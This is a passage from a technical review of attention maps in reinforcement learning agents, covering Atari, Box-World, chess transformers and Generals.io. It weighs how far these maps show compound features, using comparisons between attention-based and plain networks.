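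These attentive phases resemble those in Breakout, though the game and the kind of training are different. They give less support to the idea that heads build compound features, because the most striking maps show agents selecting a single enemy. Like the Atari examples, they come from selected episodes, and the paper matches them to the course of the battle by eye.

*STAIRS-Former* also includes maps averaged over whole episodes, where the focus on important units looks weaker than at single time steps. Averaging has this effect when a head shifts its focus during an episode. If a head puts 0.9 on enemy 2 and 0.05 on enemy 0 for half the battle, then swaps them for the other half, the average is 0.475 for both. The averaged map would look like shared attention, although the head never focuses on both at once. Compounds should therefore be counted by classifying the map at each time step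 before adding up the results.

A competing agent called HiSSD has diffuse maps throughout, which *STAIRS-Former* presents as a weakness. Sharp attention may help, but an agent can evidently win without it. On the easiest set of battles, HiSSD succeeded 99.2% of the time after learning from expert games, against 99.0% for STAIRS-Former. After learning from recordings of mediocre play, HiSSD succeeded 72.5% of the time, against 84.1% for STAIRS-Former.

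Evidence from Atari itself suggests the opposite of the 2020 reading. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on 13 Atari games with one token per object, containing its type, position and velocity. One version used screen coordinates for positions, while the other used positions relative to an important object, usually the one the player controls. On a scale where 1 is human level, the version with screen coordinates scored 0.54 and the relative one 1.10.

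Attention layers can subtract one position from another, as Derstroff and colleagues point out. But if training reliably produced compounds like "ball y minus player y", giving the agent precomputed differences should have helped much less than it did. The researchers also shifted every coordinate by the same amount, which leaves all distances between objects unchanged. The agent with screen coordinates lost half its score, though this shift would not have affected an agent that based its decisions only on relative positions.

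This is a reason not to assume that an agent which attends to two positions together has learned the distance between them. It doesn't refute Bramlage and Cortese, whose agents have different tokens and who never claimed that the compounds were exact differences. The shifted coordinates may also have given later layers inputs outside the range they were trained on. Derstroff and colleagues base their case on scores, so we don't know what the weaker agent's attention maps look like.

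Other recent work comes closer to the counting that the Atari maps lack. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages attention over 50 agents in a custom version of Pong with two balls. The agents focus more on one ball or the other, depending on which of two variants of the game they were trained on. This held when the researchers swapped the balls' colours and trained 20 more agents. But the averages give only one figure per object, so they can't show which objects an agent attends to together.

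*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) measures the spread of attention in all 40 heads of a network that predicts what happens next in Atari games. The entropy of the weights ranges from 1.0 to 1.75, out of a maximum of 2.83, which is equivalent to an even split over roughly 3 to 6 of the 17 tokens. On average, then, these heads attend to several tokens but not all of them. The tokens come from the screen image, and the network simulates the game but has no policy. Taking the same measurement on Bramlage and Cortese's agents, after summing each variable's attention weights across time steps, would help considerably in determining which of their two readings is right.

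Any test of what a head does would have to cover many game states. In the Generals.io agent, Straka and colleagues noticed that many heads seem to change their function when the situation changes, for instance at the first contact with an enemy unit. A label like "the head for ball x and enemy y" may therefore stop being accurate a few seconds after the moment shown in the figure.

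## Attention maps over image regions and board squares

An agent that plays from the screen has tokens for regions of the image rather than for state variables such as "ball y". The region containing the ball indicates the ball's height. When the ball moves to another region, an attention head that tracks it has to shift its weight to another column of the attention map. Each column label still identifies a region exactly, but the reader has to infer which state variable the network takes from that region.

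A head that puts a weight of 0.8 on the region with the ball could pass on the region's address, its content, or both. The address gives the ball's position, while the content may only indicate that a ball is present. Counting variables also becomes less reliable, because a ball on the border between two regions can produce two large weights, and a ball touching the paddle can put two objects under one weight. Chess squares don't have this problem, since each holds at most one piece, but the same column of the attention map can represent a queen on one move and an empty square on the next.

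### Relating one object to another

*Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi, Raposo et al., 2018) introduces a game called Box-World to test whether attention learns relations between objects. The game takes place in a 12 × 12 pixel room with coloured keys and locked boxes. Each box is a pair of pixels. The right pixel is the lock, whose colour determines which key opens it, and the left pixel is the content, usually another key. The agent has to open the correct boxes in the correct order to reach a white gem. Each key works only once, and opening a wrong box makes the level unsolvable.

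Two small convolutional layers turn the image into a grid of vectors. The network appends each vector's grid coordinates to it and uses the results as tokens. In one attention head, each key in the game attends mostly to the locks it can open. In another, each key attends mostly to the agent, which might help with navigation.

In the standard game a key has the same colour as its lock, so the first head may simply be matching colours. Zambaldi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each colour encoded as a separate category and keys paired with locks arbitrarily. Keys still attended to the locks they could open, and locks attended to their keys.

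This is better evidence of a conjunction than the Atari maps over named variables, because each attention weight depends on the colours of the key and the lock together. Key A gives a large weight to lock A and a small one to lock B, and key B does the reverse, so the double difference in attention weights is far from zero. However, the policy might not depend on the colours in the same way.

The agent's behaviour suggests that it uses the relation. Zambaldi and colleagues tested it on levels where reaching the gem required key-lock pairs that it had never needed for this in training. It solved 97% of them, while an agent with extra convolutional layers instead of attention solved 13%. The pairs had appeared in training on branches that led to dead ends, so the agent could have learned about them there. On paths of 6 to 10 boxes, longer than any in training, the attention agent solved over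 88% of levels. The other agent solved 5% at length 6 and none at 8 or 10.

A single attention layer was enough when the dead-end branches were short, but long branches required more layers. This fits the theory of two-stage lookups described earlier, because checking a branch means following a key to a lock, the lock to the next key, and so on. Part of that chain may never appear in the attention maps, because the two layers before attention use 2 × 2 windows. Each token therefore draws on a 3 × 3 block of pixels, which can include both a lock and the key stored beside it.

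### Attention to empty places

In *Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents*, Mott, Zoran and colleagues (2019) used a related design for agents trained on 57 Atari games. The queries come from the agent's memory of earlier steps and only the keys and values come from the image, so the design isn't quite self-attention. Each of four heads assigns weights to a 27 × 20 grid of locations and returns one summary vector.

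The key at each location has 8 numbers for content and 64 for position. The query has the same two parts, so the score is a sum:

score = q_what · k_content + q_where · k_position

If the "where" part of the query is zero, the head attends to a kind of object anywhere on the screen, and the summary vector contains the object's position. If the "what" part is zero, the head attends to a chosen place, and the summary vector describes whatever is there. Both queries can produce the same bright spot on the attention map.

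The score is the sum of a "what" part and a "where" part, so Mott and colleagues can colour each spot by the part that contributes more. In the racing game Enduro, one head scans the horizon for cars using a mixture of the two parts, then tracks them using mostly "what". Another head uses mostly "where" and stays on the road just ahead of the player's car.

The paper calls the second pattern a tripwire. In Space Invaders, two spots of attention follow the player's ship, one on each side, and when a bullet enters one of them, the agent moves the other way. In Breakout, attention first spreads around the ball and then narrows to a point on its path. When the ball gets there, the agent moves towards it.

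In Space Invaders, the attention map highlights empty space before the bullet arrives, so looking under the bright spots would reveal no variables. The spot's position depends on the ship and its content on the bullet. If a bullet at a given place matters only when the ship is beside it, the agent has a conjunction of the two positions, even though the map looks like simple selection. Mott and colleagues describe these spots as tripwires, based on watching the agents play. A direct test would combine two ship positions with two bullet positions and calculate the double difference of the logits for moving left and right.

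Researchers tested whether agents act on what they attend to by pasting a fish into the Seaquest image at a time and place where none ever appears in training. The agent attended to the fish, moved towards it, fired and turned away. Because the fish wasn't part of the game, the shot didn't remove it, and the agent turned back and fired again. This behavior rules out a memorized routine, but the agent could react this way whether it represents the fish and the submarine jointly or separately.

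Another of their tests helps supply the threshold that was missing from the Atari maps over named variables. They set every weight below a tenth of the map's maximum to zero and rescaled the rest, and scores in four games stayed broadly the same. For these agents, it is therefore reasonable to ignore regions weighted below a tenth of the maximum when counting what a head combines. Some heads are still diffuse after this cutoff, but a diffuse head can keep objects separate if each object affects different components of the value vectors.

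Tang, Nguyen and Ha (2020), in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents*, used attention only to select image patches. Their AttentionAgent cuts the screen into 529 overlapping patches and calculates an ordinary attention map over them, but it has no value vectors. It sums each column of the map to get the total attention each patch receives, and keeps the ten patches with the highest totals. A recurrent controller with 16 units receives only the coordinates of these ten patches (20 numbers) and chooses the action. Any compound feature therefore has to form in the controller, because the attention map only determines which coordinates the controller receives.

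The agent has 3,667 parameters and drives well in a car-racing game, where it mostly selects patches along the edge of the road. In a game based on Doom, where it has to dodge fireballs, it selects the fireballs but also patches on the status panel at the bottom of the screen. Tang and colleagues suspect that the controller uses the panel as an anchor to estimate its distance from the fireballs. If so, the panel adds little information, because it never moves and the fireball's coordinates already determine the distance, just as ball x did when the paddle's x was constant. Alternatively, the agent may select the panel only because it must always choose ten patches and a fixed one does no harm.

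In a blog post about the same agent, *Using Selective Attention in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Tang and Ha (2020) replaced the grass around the track with random noise and trained a new agent from scratch. It got round the track, though not very well, and attended only to the noise. They think it inferred the lane's position from the number of selected patches on the left and right of the screen. The agent paid no attention to the road, even though the road's position is the variable that matters most for driving. The map accurately showed which patches the agent selected, but it can't be read as a list of relevant objects.

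### Counting combinations

Most of these maps show selected moments. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) instead uses a stated threshold to count which objects receive attention together, in 50 agents for each of three versions of Pong. The first version is ordinary Pong, the second adds a ball that brings no reward, and the third has two balls that both affect the reward.

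These agents are convolutional networks without self-attention. "Attention" here means relevance, which the researchers calculate by distributing the network's output backwards, layer by layer, until each pixel has a share. They do this for the neurons in the last hidden layer that matter most for the action. A neuron counts towards a combination, such as ball and paddle, if each of those objects has more than a quarter of the relevance of the neuron's top object and all other objects have none.

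In all three versions, the agents commonly attended to the ball or balls alone, with their own paddle, or with the opponent's paddle. Bramlage and Cortese saw similar combinations in their Pong maps, but those maps covered one moment, while this result comes from 150 frames per agent. Attention to the agent's own paddle appeared late in training, at about the time scores rose.

Beylier and colleagues also checked the measure against behaviour. They created 100 situations where both balls reach the agent's side at the same time, too far apart for the paddle to hit both. The agent generally went for the ball that got more of its attention. Agents from the second version still sometimes went for the worthless ball, which was consistent with the attention they gave it.

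These combinations still show only which objects receive attention together. The method may also miss the most useful combinations because it passes relevance back only through positive weights. Comparing the heights of the ball and paddle, for example, requires subtracting one from the other. But if the ball excites a neuron and the paddle inhibits it, the neuron may appear to depend on the ball alone.

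Even when an agent has self-attention, a published "attention" picture may show something other than its attention weights. Manchin, Abbasnejad and van den Hengel (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning with Attention that Works*, added self-attention to Atari agents, but their pictures highlight image regions according to the gradient of the chosen action's score. These pictures are closer to the policy than attention weights are, but they don't show which inputs any attention head combines.

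Pham and Cangelosi (2025), in *Pay Attention to What and Where?*, object to using several heads because the heads give inconsistent pictures. In Mott and colleagues' maps, for example, the player's character appears in head 3 in Space Invaders and in head 1 in River Raid. This inconsistency means little, because the two agents were trained separately and head numbers are arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with the weights applied to their outputs, leaves the network's output unchanged.

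Pham and Cangelosi's more serious complaint is that in Space Invaders, one head's attention on the enemies is shifted up and to the left, and another's is shifted down and to the left. They attribute this to the convolutional layers, whose overlapping windows spread one object over several grid locations. Each location in Mott and colleagues' grid covers about 8 × 8 pixels, so a shift of one or two locations could make attention to a ship look like attention to the space beside it. This is a reason for some caution about tripwires, although it wouldn't explain why the agent reacts when a bullet enters one.

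Pham and Cangelosi's own network uses windows that don't overlap and produces a single mask. They judge the result by eye, noting that interpretability has no standard benchmark. The objects in their maps look sharper and better aligned. But the mask only multiplies the features at each location by a weight, so any combining across locations happens in later layers. If both the ball and the paddle are bright, the mask can't show whether the network uses them together. Separate heads at least suggest a grouping, so the single mask is easier to read partly because it has less information about compound features.

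### Chess heads that follow the pieces

The largest network in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* has 480 attention heads, 32 in each of its 15 layers. According to the paper, which gives no count, most of them represent how one kind of piece moves. For any receiving square, such a head attends to the squares that are a bishop, knight, rook or king move away, depending on the head. These patterns barely change between positions, and a bishop head attends along the diagonals even when no bishop is left on the board.

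The network's scores make such fixed patterns easy to learn. For every pair of squares i and j, each head adds one learned vector to the query and another to the key. Writing these as a_ij and b_ij, and leaving out the scaling, the score is

(q_i + a_ij) · (k_j + b_ij) = q_i · k_j + q_i · b_ij + a_ij · k_j + a_ij · b_ij

The last term does not depend on the pieces, so it is the same in every position. If it dominates, the head always attends to the same squares.

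An attention map from a bishop head shows which squares the head reads, but not which piece matters. The square d4 has 13 other squares on its diagonals, so with even weights each would get about 0.08, and the head would output an average of what stands on them. An average with fixed weights can't produce a conjunction by itself, but the network adds d4's existing vector to it, so the token now contains both "bishop here" and "enemy queen somewhere on the diagonals". The feed-forward step could then detect the two together. This would be a useful compound feature, but the attention map would look the same whether or not the network computed it.

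Other heads depend on the pieces. One in the first layer always attends to the opponent's queen. Another, in the last layer, gives roughly equal weights to all the opponent's pieces, which the paper suggests may help to estimate the difference in material or the stage of the game. Averaging normally loses the number of pieces, since one knight and one pawn have the same average as two of each. But each side always has exactly one king, whose share of the average is 1/16 when all the side's pieces are on the board and 1/4 when four are left, so a later layer could recover the number of pieces from that share.

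The best candidate for a conjunction is a head in layer 11 that attends to pieces that can move to the receiving square. A bishop on c1 might be able to reach f4, but a rook on c1 can't, and which squares the bishop can reach depends on where they are. The attention weight must therefore depend on the kind of piece and the geometry together. If the description also holds for blocked lines, the weight must depend on the squares in between as well. Heads of this type appear in networks of different sizes, but always in the second half of the layers. The paper's interpretation is that they rely on information about piece movement from earlier layers. The evidence for all these labels is visual, and this report covers experiments that remove chess heads later.

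### Separate maps for geometry and content

The Chessformer of Monroe and colleagues makes it possible to see how much of a weight comes from geometry. It calculates each score as the usual match between query and key plus a "geometric attention bias":

score(i, j) = q_i · k_j / √d + B_ij(board)

To produce B, the network compresses the whole board into a short vector. From this vector, it calculates a set of coefficients for each head and uses them to mix learned templates, each a 64 × 64 table of biases. The largest version of Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves, has 128 templates, which all heads and layers share.

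To find out how the two parts divide the work, Monroe and colleagues took 30,000 positions from human games and correlated rows of each part with other rows of the same part:

| Average correlation between rows | Geometric bias | Query-key match |
|---|---|---|
| Same receiving square, different positions | 0.770 | 0.230 |
| Different receiving squares, same position | 0.005 | 0.816 |

The bias is fairly stable across positions but differs between squares, as expected if it reflects board geometry. The query-key match changes with the position but is similar for every receiving square, so it seems to work mostly as a shared list of important squares. If it mainly captured relations between particular pairs of pieces, like the keys and locks in Box-World, the rows would differ much more.

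Adding the two parts before softmax has the effect of multiplying them, since e^(a+b) = e^a × e^b. For a white rook on c1, Monroe and colleagues show that the query-key match highlights important pieces and the bias highlights squares a rook's move away. Here is an invented version in which each part adds 3 to the score of the squares it favours:

| Kind of square | Match | Bias | Number of squares | Weight of each |
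|---|---|---|---|---|
| Important and a rook's move away | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Important only | 3 | 0 | 5 | 0.025 |
| A rook's move away only | 0 | 3 | 13 | 0.025 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 45 | 0.001 |

The square with both properties gets 20 times the weight of a square with just one. A head with two simple score maps can select something like "an important piece that this rook could attack". The finished attention map would show one bright square, so a reader with only that map couldn't distinguish this head from one that always attends to the important piece.

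The bias and the query-key match are therefore best plotted separately, before softmax. If a square is bright because of the bias, the map mostly reflects the rules of chess and is weak evidence that the network is using the piece on that square. If it is bright because of the query-key match, the piece probably matters. The correlations alone can't show which part dominates in a given head, because they are averaged over all heads and ignore the size of each part. A bias that ranges over ten points would dominate a match that ranges over one, but the correlations in the table would be the same.

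Because the bias depends on the whole board, a piece can change the attention weight between two squares without being on either of them. In one head of Leela-CF, the network that learned from an engine's games, the bias covers a wide range of piece movement early in the game and mainly king movement later. The stage of the game therefore affects what this head attends to, although no row or column of the attention map represents it. In a standard first layer, by contrast, the score between two tokens depends only on those two tokens.

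Monroe and colleagues also split the network's feed-forward activity into smaller features, some of which respond to forks and pins, but that is a different method from reading attention maps.

### A head that finds the hidden general

In Generals.io, each player tries to capture the other's general. Players see only the cells they own and adjacent cells, plus a public scoreboard with each player's total army and land. The location of the opponent's general is a crucial state variable, but it is missing from the agent's input until the agent finds the general. Before then, an attention map that points to the general would have to rely on other variables.

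Straka and colleagues looked for attention heads in their superhuman agent that correspond to things a human player would care about. Most of the 56 heads had no clear interpretation, even setting aside the shifts in function mentioned earlier.

The exception is head 4 in layer 5, the second-to-last layer (both numbers count from zero). The agent's map consists of 8 × 8 patches. The agent also has a "value token", a learned vector that collects the information for the value function. The row for this token shows how much weight the head gives each patch.

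In one game the paper follows, the attention weights on turn 1 form a broad band around the agent's starting position. This fits the rules, which place the two generals at least 17 steps apart. By turn 44, after the first contact, the attention covers about a third of the map, with three main candidates for the enemy general's location. By turn 55 it concentrates around one of them, although the agent has seen nothing more of the enemy. Straka and colleagues suggest that the lack of an attack counted against the nearer candidates, since an opponent starting there could already have arrived. On turn 233 the agent can see the general, and the attention is on the general's patch.

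They then compared the head's highest weight with the general's true location on every turn of 2,048 games against itself, about 1.5 million turns in all:

| | On the general's patch | Within one patch | Average distance in patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before contact | 3% | 23% | 3.1 |
| After contact, general unseen | 32% | 79% | 1.1 |
| General revealed | 94% | 99% | 0.1 |
| Random guess | 1.6% | 12% | |

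In the middle phase, while the general is still hidden, the head does about 20 times better than a random guess at locating it, and the head's accuracy improves as time passes after contact. This result is more interesting than the head's performance once the agent has seen the general, because the input then permanently marks the cell and the head only has to select a marked patch.

Straka and colleagues report that this head puts more weight on the general's patch, on average, than any of the other 55. Picking the best of 56 heads does not explain its score. Even if each game counted as only one guess, the best of 56 randomly guessing heads would be right a little over 2% of the time. But one readable head out of 56 is no reason to expect that the others have equally clear functions, and the researchers' impression is that they don't. It would also help to know the second-best head's score.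 If it were 30%, several heads would share the information, and calling this one "the general head" would be misleading.

Random guessing is also too weak a baseline, because anyone who knows the rule about starting distances can exclude part of the map, and contact reveals where some of the enemy's units are. A head that attended to the patch where the enemy first appeared might often be within one patch of the general. Human.exe, a rule-based bot that lost all 13 of its games against the agent, already infers the general's location from the scoreboard and from where armies reappear. Comparing the head with that bot's guesses, or with a "first sighting" rule, would show how much the head adds to these simpler methods.

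### Is a belief about location a compound feature?

While the general is hidden, the agent can only estimate its location from other information, such as the agent's own starting position, the cells it has explored, the enemy units it has seen and the time. If the head combines several of these, its weights are a compound feature in the broad sense of an internal quantity built from more than one state variable, even though a peak on one patch looks like selection of a single variable, the general's location. The compound would be in the weights, whereas Bramlage and Cortese looked for it in the blended vectors that the weights produce.

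The combination probably happens before this head. By layer 5, each patch's token has been through five layers and can contain information from all over the map. Some patches could already have a key for "the general may be here", and the head would only have to find them. The attention map would then show the result of the combination but not the variables that went into it.

The suggested explanation for turn 55 would require a conjunction of time and distance, because time without an attack should count against a nearby patch much more than against a distant one. One could test this by changing the turn number in the input while keeping the board fixed, and checking whether the scores of nearby patches fall more than those of distant ones. The test should use the scores before softmax, because softmax creates interactions of its own. The explanation rests on one game so far, and Straka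 and colleagues offer it only as a possibility.

A belief should also have a degree of confidence. If the head's weights work as probabilities, patches with a weight of 0.4 should contain the general about 40% of the time. The published figures mostly concern the highest weight, so they show that the head often gives the most weight to the right area, but not whether the weights match how often the general is there.

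Straka and colleagues state that their results don't establish that the head has a causal role in the policy. The network's design is another reason for caution, because the value function reads the value token directly, but the policy reads only the map tokens. Information the value token collects in layer 5 can therefore affect the agent's moves only if map tokens attend to it in the one remaining layer. This row of the attention map may have more to do with the agent's estimate of its chance of winning than with where it sends its army.

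## Comparing agents trained with and without the ability to combine variables

An attention map can show which variables an agent combines, but not whether it needs to combine them. Researchers can test this by training one agent that can combine variables and another that can't, then comparing their scores. Bramlage and Cortese (2022) did this in three experiments on Pong, DemonAttack and Asteroids. They trained each agent ten times per game and condition, with new random initial weights each time.

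### Selecting or mixing

The first experiment compares the two versions of attention-weighted reinforcement learning defined earlier. The select-only agent keeps only the diagonal of the attention map, while the mixing agent keeps the whole map. The games supply 8, 10 and 41 variables per time step, most of which matter for play.

The mixing agent learned all three games, while the select-only agent improved a little on Pong and failed on DemonAttack and Asteroids. Bramlage and Cortese conclude that performance depends largely on building compound features, and they attribute the failures to the demands of those two games. In DemonAttack, the player has to line up a spaceship, fire and see whether the shot hits while avoiding enemy fire. Asteroids has many more objects to track, and each can move in 16 directions instead of two.

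In the select-only agent, the value function and every logit are sums with one term per variable. Each term can be nonlinear, because a variable's content can affect its own weight, but it depends on only that variable, so no single output can contain a conjunction of variables. This assumes the weights are raw dot products, since a softmax along the diagonal would introduce interactions between variables.

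Such an agent can still line up its shot before firing, because the final softmax compares the actions with one another. Suppose that in DemonAttack the gap g is the ship's horizontal position minus the enemy's, and that the logits are g for "left", −g for "right" and 2 for "fire". All three are plain sums. When the ship is level with the enemy, the probability of firing is 0.79. At a gap of 4 it falls to 0.12, because "left" now has the highest logit.

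The value function has only one output, so it lacks this advantage. If an enemy straight ahead is worth more than one to either side, the value must peak where the ship's and enemy's positions are equal. Adding one term for the ship's position to another for the enemy's cannot produce that peak. During training, PPO compares the result of each action with the value function's prediction, so a poor value function can hold back a policy even when the policy itself needs only a sum.

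Something like this may have happened in Pong. Bramlage and Cortese attribute the select-only agent's small improvement to the linear rule mentioned earlier, which wins a majority of matches. But the select-only agent could represent that rule and still didn't reach a competitive score, so its inability to form conjunctions in the policy can't be the whole explanation. Besides the value function, the weights may also contribute, because raw dot products have no upper limit and two layers of them could be hard to train.

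### Two changes at once

The comparison has a more basic problem. In the mixing agent, a fully connected layer follows the second attention layer and feeds the policy and the value function. The select-only agent doesn't have this layer. Bramlage and Cortese left it out on purpose, to stay close to the human model of Leong and colleagues, which values each feature separately. As a result, the two agents differ both in their attention and in what comes after it:

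| | No fully connected layer after attention | Fully connected layer after attention |
|---|---|---|
| Attention can only select | Small gain on Pong, failure on the other two games | Untested |
| Attention can mix | Untested | Success on all three games |

An agent in the upper right cell could use attention to scale each variable and leave all the combining to the fully connected layer, which can subtract the paddle's height from the ball's or form a conjunction of the two. If this agent learned DemonAttack, that would show the game can be learned without mixing variables in the attention layers. The lower left cell is also informative because content-dependent attention weights can produce conjunctions without relying on later layers.

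The experiment does support the claim that variables have to be combined somewhere between the game and the output. This could even happen before learning starts, if a linear learner is given compound features as inputs. *The Arcade Learning Environment* describes a linear learner that works from the screen, as well as the one that works from memory bits. Its inputs, called BASS features, record which colours appear in each of 224 screen tiles and include every pairwise combination of these facts. BASS reduces the palette from 128 colours to 8 to keep the number of pairs manageable, which still leaves about 1.6 million. *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning* (2015) also gives a linear learner compound features, starting from similar tiles and adding features for the pairwise spatial relationships between objects.

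### Distractors from parallel games

The second experiment includes three baseline networks that combine variables without attention. The first processes each variable separately, then passes the results through two fully connected layers. It resembles the untested agent in the upper right cell but lacks the selection step. The second is a convolutional network, which slides filters 3, 5 and 7 items wide along the list of variables. Its two convolutional layers cannot combine variables more than 12 places apart. The third uses up to 20 convolutional layers, enough to cover the whole list. It has far more parameters than the other networks, which are all of similar size.

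The distractor variables come from parallel copies of the same game, played by a separate, already trained agent. A distractor ball moves just like the real one but doesn't affect the score. One extra copy doubles the number of input variables, and three quadruple it, to 32 per time step in Pong, 40 in DemonAttack and 164 in Asteroids.

The attention agent got the best scores overall, with and without distractors. In Pong it still played well with seven extra copies. The deep convolutional network came close in DemonAttack and Asteroids under heavy noise, in both final score and speed of learning. The fully connected network did poorly with distractors. Bramlage and Cortese attribute this to the many weights it devotes to irrelevant variables, and note that its number of weights has to grow with the square of the number of variables.

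The deep convolutional network has no attention, yet it did well on the two games where the select-only agent failed. This is evidence against the claim that variables can only be combined in attention. The network's size makes the comparison uneven, so attention could still be a more efficient way to combine variables without being necessary.

The attention agent's lead over the fully connected network is also weak evidence for compound features. The fully connected network can represent conjunctions, so its difficulty with distractors must lie in learning what to ignore. A distractor ball takes the same range of values as the real one, so an agent can hardly tell them apart by value and has to learn which addresses belong to the game it is playing. An agent could be excellent at this selection regardless of how it combines the remaining variables.

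### Random noise and the order of the variables

In a simpler version of the distractor test, Bramlage and Cortese (2020) added 8, 32 or 128 random noise variables to the input in seven Atari games. They compared an attention network (139,000 parameters) with a convolutional network (148,000) and a fully connected network (146,000) of about the same size.

With one attention head, the agent learned quickly when there was little noise, but the convolutional network seemed to hold up better as the noise increased. With four heads, the agent learned slowly, but its scores stayed stable even with 128 noise variables. So self-attention alone doesn't make an agent resistant to noise. Several heads may help because they can attend to different variables at once, though the scores alone aren't enough to establish this.

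Bramlage and Cortese suspected that attention's advantage came from its ability to relate variables anywhere in the list. To check, they retrained the convolutional and attention agents on Pong with 8 noise variables, this time placing all the relevant variables next to one another. The convolutional agent improved, while the attention agent's performance stayed about the same.

This test is well chosen because it changes neither the game nor the information in the input. The convolutional agent could evidently make good use of the relevant variables once its filters could reach them together, so its handicap in the other runs came partly from the shuffled list. Attention avoids this problem because any token can attend to any other in a single layer, which is an advantage when the order is arbitrary. A higher score for attention may therefore reflect easier access to the variables rather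 than a better way of combining them.

### Attention by address or by content

The third experiment compares the full agent, without distractors, to the two versions described earlier: the address-only agent, whose attention weights are fixed, and the content-only agent. Both scored lower on average than the full agent. The address-only agent came fairly close, while the content-only agent learned much more slowly and had far lower top scores.

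Bramlage and Cortese take this as evidence that an agent needs both kinds of attention. The address-only result also helps with the missing-layer problem. With fixed weights, an attention layer computes the same weighted sums for every input, which a fully connected layer can also learn to compute. If the up-scaling layers after each attention step are linear, as their name suggests, a conjunction can form only in the final fully connected layer, which the select-only agent lacked. In that case, the address-only agent played nearly as well as the full one even though its attention could mix variables but not make them interact.

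According to the paper, the content-only agent has no information about which variable it is attending to. This explains its failure more specifically than its reliance on what is currently salient. Suppose the ball is at height 80 and the enemy paddle is at 120, and then they swap heights. The row for player y stays the same because it sums the same values with the same weights. Only the rows for ball y and enemy y change. Nothing in the player's row distinguishes the ball from the enemy, so the agent can't compare its own paddle with the ball there.

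An agent can still work without fixed addresses, however. In *The Sensory Neuron as a Transformer*, Tang and Ha (2021) feed each input to its own copy of the same small network, and the copies communicate through attention. The agent still performs its task when the order of the inputs changes several times during an episode. The copies also integrate the information they receive, so each may be able to identify its type of input from how that input behaves. The content-only Atari agent receives four time steps as separate tokens, which makes identifying inputs this way much harder.

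### Attention against plain networks in newer agents

Later comparisons give attention a less consistent advantage. Derstroff and colleagues, whose tests with relative coordinates came up earlier, also trained a plain network on the same object data. Their overall scores, where 1 is human level, were:

| | Screen coordinates | Coordinates relative to an important object |
|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.62 | 0.77 |
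| Transformer | 0.54 | 1.10 |

With screen coordinates as input, the transformer did slightly worse than the plain network, even though its attention layers could relate the objects to one another. It did better only when the input already contained the differences in position. Derstroff and colleagues suggest that attention can then use each object's relative position separately and combine the results, while a plain network has to learn the structure from one long list.

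Scores differed widely between games, which the averages don't show. With screen coordinates, the transformer scored 323 in Breakout and the plain network scored 131, but in Boxing the transformer scored −11 and the plain network scored 93. Both scored 18 in Pong. The transformer also averages its final tokens into one vector before the outputs, whereas Bramlage and Cortese's fully connected layer reads each row separately, so the two sets of results don't contradict each other. Still, they make it hard to argue that attention reliably finds useful combinations when the designer leaves them out.

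*Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Jelley and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns a model of the game and trains its policy on imagined play. The comparison concerns only the policy, which is the last part of the agent. On Boxing, a policy with attention had no advantage over a plain one. On Pong, it learned to return the ball just as quickly but was slower to learn how to score. The evidence is the length of the games, which grew at about the same rate for both policies up to 50,000 steps, as the rallies got longer, and then shortened more slowly for the attention policy.

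Zhang and colleagues think that the attention policy overfits to what it learned first. Compound features should help most with scoring in Pong, since a good shot depends on where the opponent is. But the model of the game already uses attention between objects, so both policies receive vectors that may contain compound features. The experiment shows that a second round of attention wasn't needed in the two games tested.

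### One gate per variable

The closest match to the untested agent, which would select variables without mixing them and then pass them to an ordinary network, comes from robotics-style control. In *A Simple Baseline for Learning Approximate State Abstractions in Factored State Spaces*, Senapati and Hanna (2026) multiply each input variable by its own learned gate, a number between 0 and 1. Each gate starts at 0.5 and changes during training, but it doesn't depend on the current input. An ordinary fully connected network then receives the scaled variables.

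The gates don't let the network represent anything new. Multiplying a variable by 0.3 and then by a weight of 2 is the same as using a weight of 0.6 without a gate. Any benefit must therefore come from easier learning, and the network after the gates must do all the combining of variables.

Senapati and Hanna tested this on 12 continuous-control tasks, in which an agent moves a simulated body such as a walker, swimmer or finger. They added 40 distractor variables to the relevant ones. Half were random noise, each with its own fixed offset, and half were linear functions of the agent's actions. For each of three standard training methods (SAC, TD3 and PPO), they compared the gated agent with an ordinary one that received the same input and with an "oracle" that received only the relevant variables.

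The distractors clearly hurt the ordinary agent. The gated agent learned faster and approached the oracle's performance on average, using only reward to identify which variables mattered. In a reaching task, all but two of the gates settled near 0 or 1. In a harder swimming task, the gates stayed at intermediate values but were still higher for the relevant variables than for the distractors.

The gates worked when they learned from the policy's errors or the value function's errors alone. A single set of gates that learned from both reduced returns to almost zero. Senapati and Hanna conclude that the two give conflicting training signals. In attention agents too, the policy and the value function may need different information from the same variables, as in the DemonAttack example above.

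### Fixed gates and input-dependent masks

*MaDi* (2023) describes a mask that an agent recalculates for every observation, so it depends on the input, as attention weights do. In Senapati and Hanna's tests, the fixed gates did about as well as this mask with TD3 and better with SAC. The fixed gates also outperformed CBM, a more elaborate method that models rewards and dynamics to decide which variables to keep. CBM came close to the gates on its original walker and cheetah tasks but fell well behind across all 12 tasks.

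*TransMASK* (2026) also uses a fixed mask and gives a reason to prefer one. If the mask depends on the input, irrelevant variables can influence the agent through the mask even when their own weights are zero. For example, a distractor could lower the weight on a relevant variable whenever the distractor's value is high. The same mechanism lets a car's direction gate its speed, so content-dependent weights make both useful and useless conjunctions possible.

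But the comparison favours fixed gates, because the same variables are irrelevant at every moment of these tasks. *MaDi* works on images, where a pixel can belong to the background in one frame and to an important object in the next. Many game variables also matter only some of the time. In Seaquest, a fixed gate has to let the oxygen level through for the whole game, and the network behind it has to determine when oxygen matters. Senapati and Hanna cite Bramlage and Cortese's agent but didn't use self-attention between variables as a baseline.

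### What the regression analysis proves

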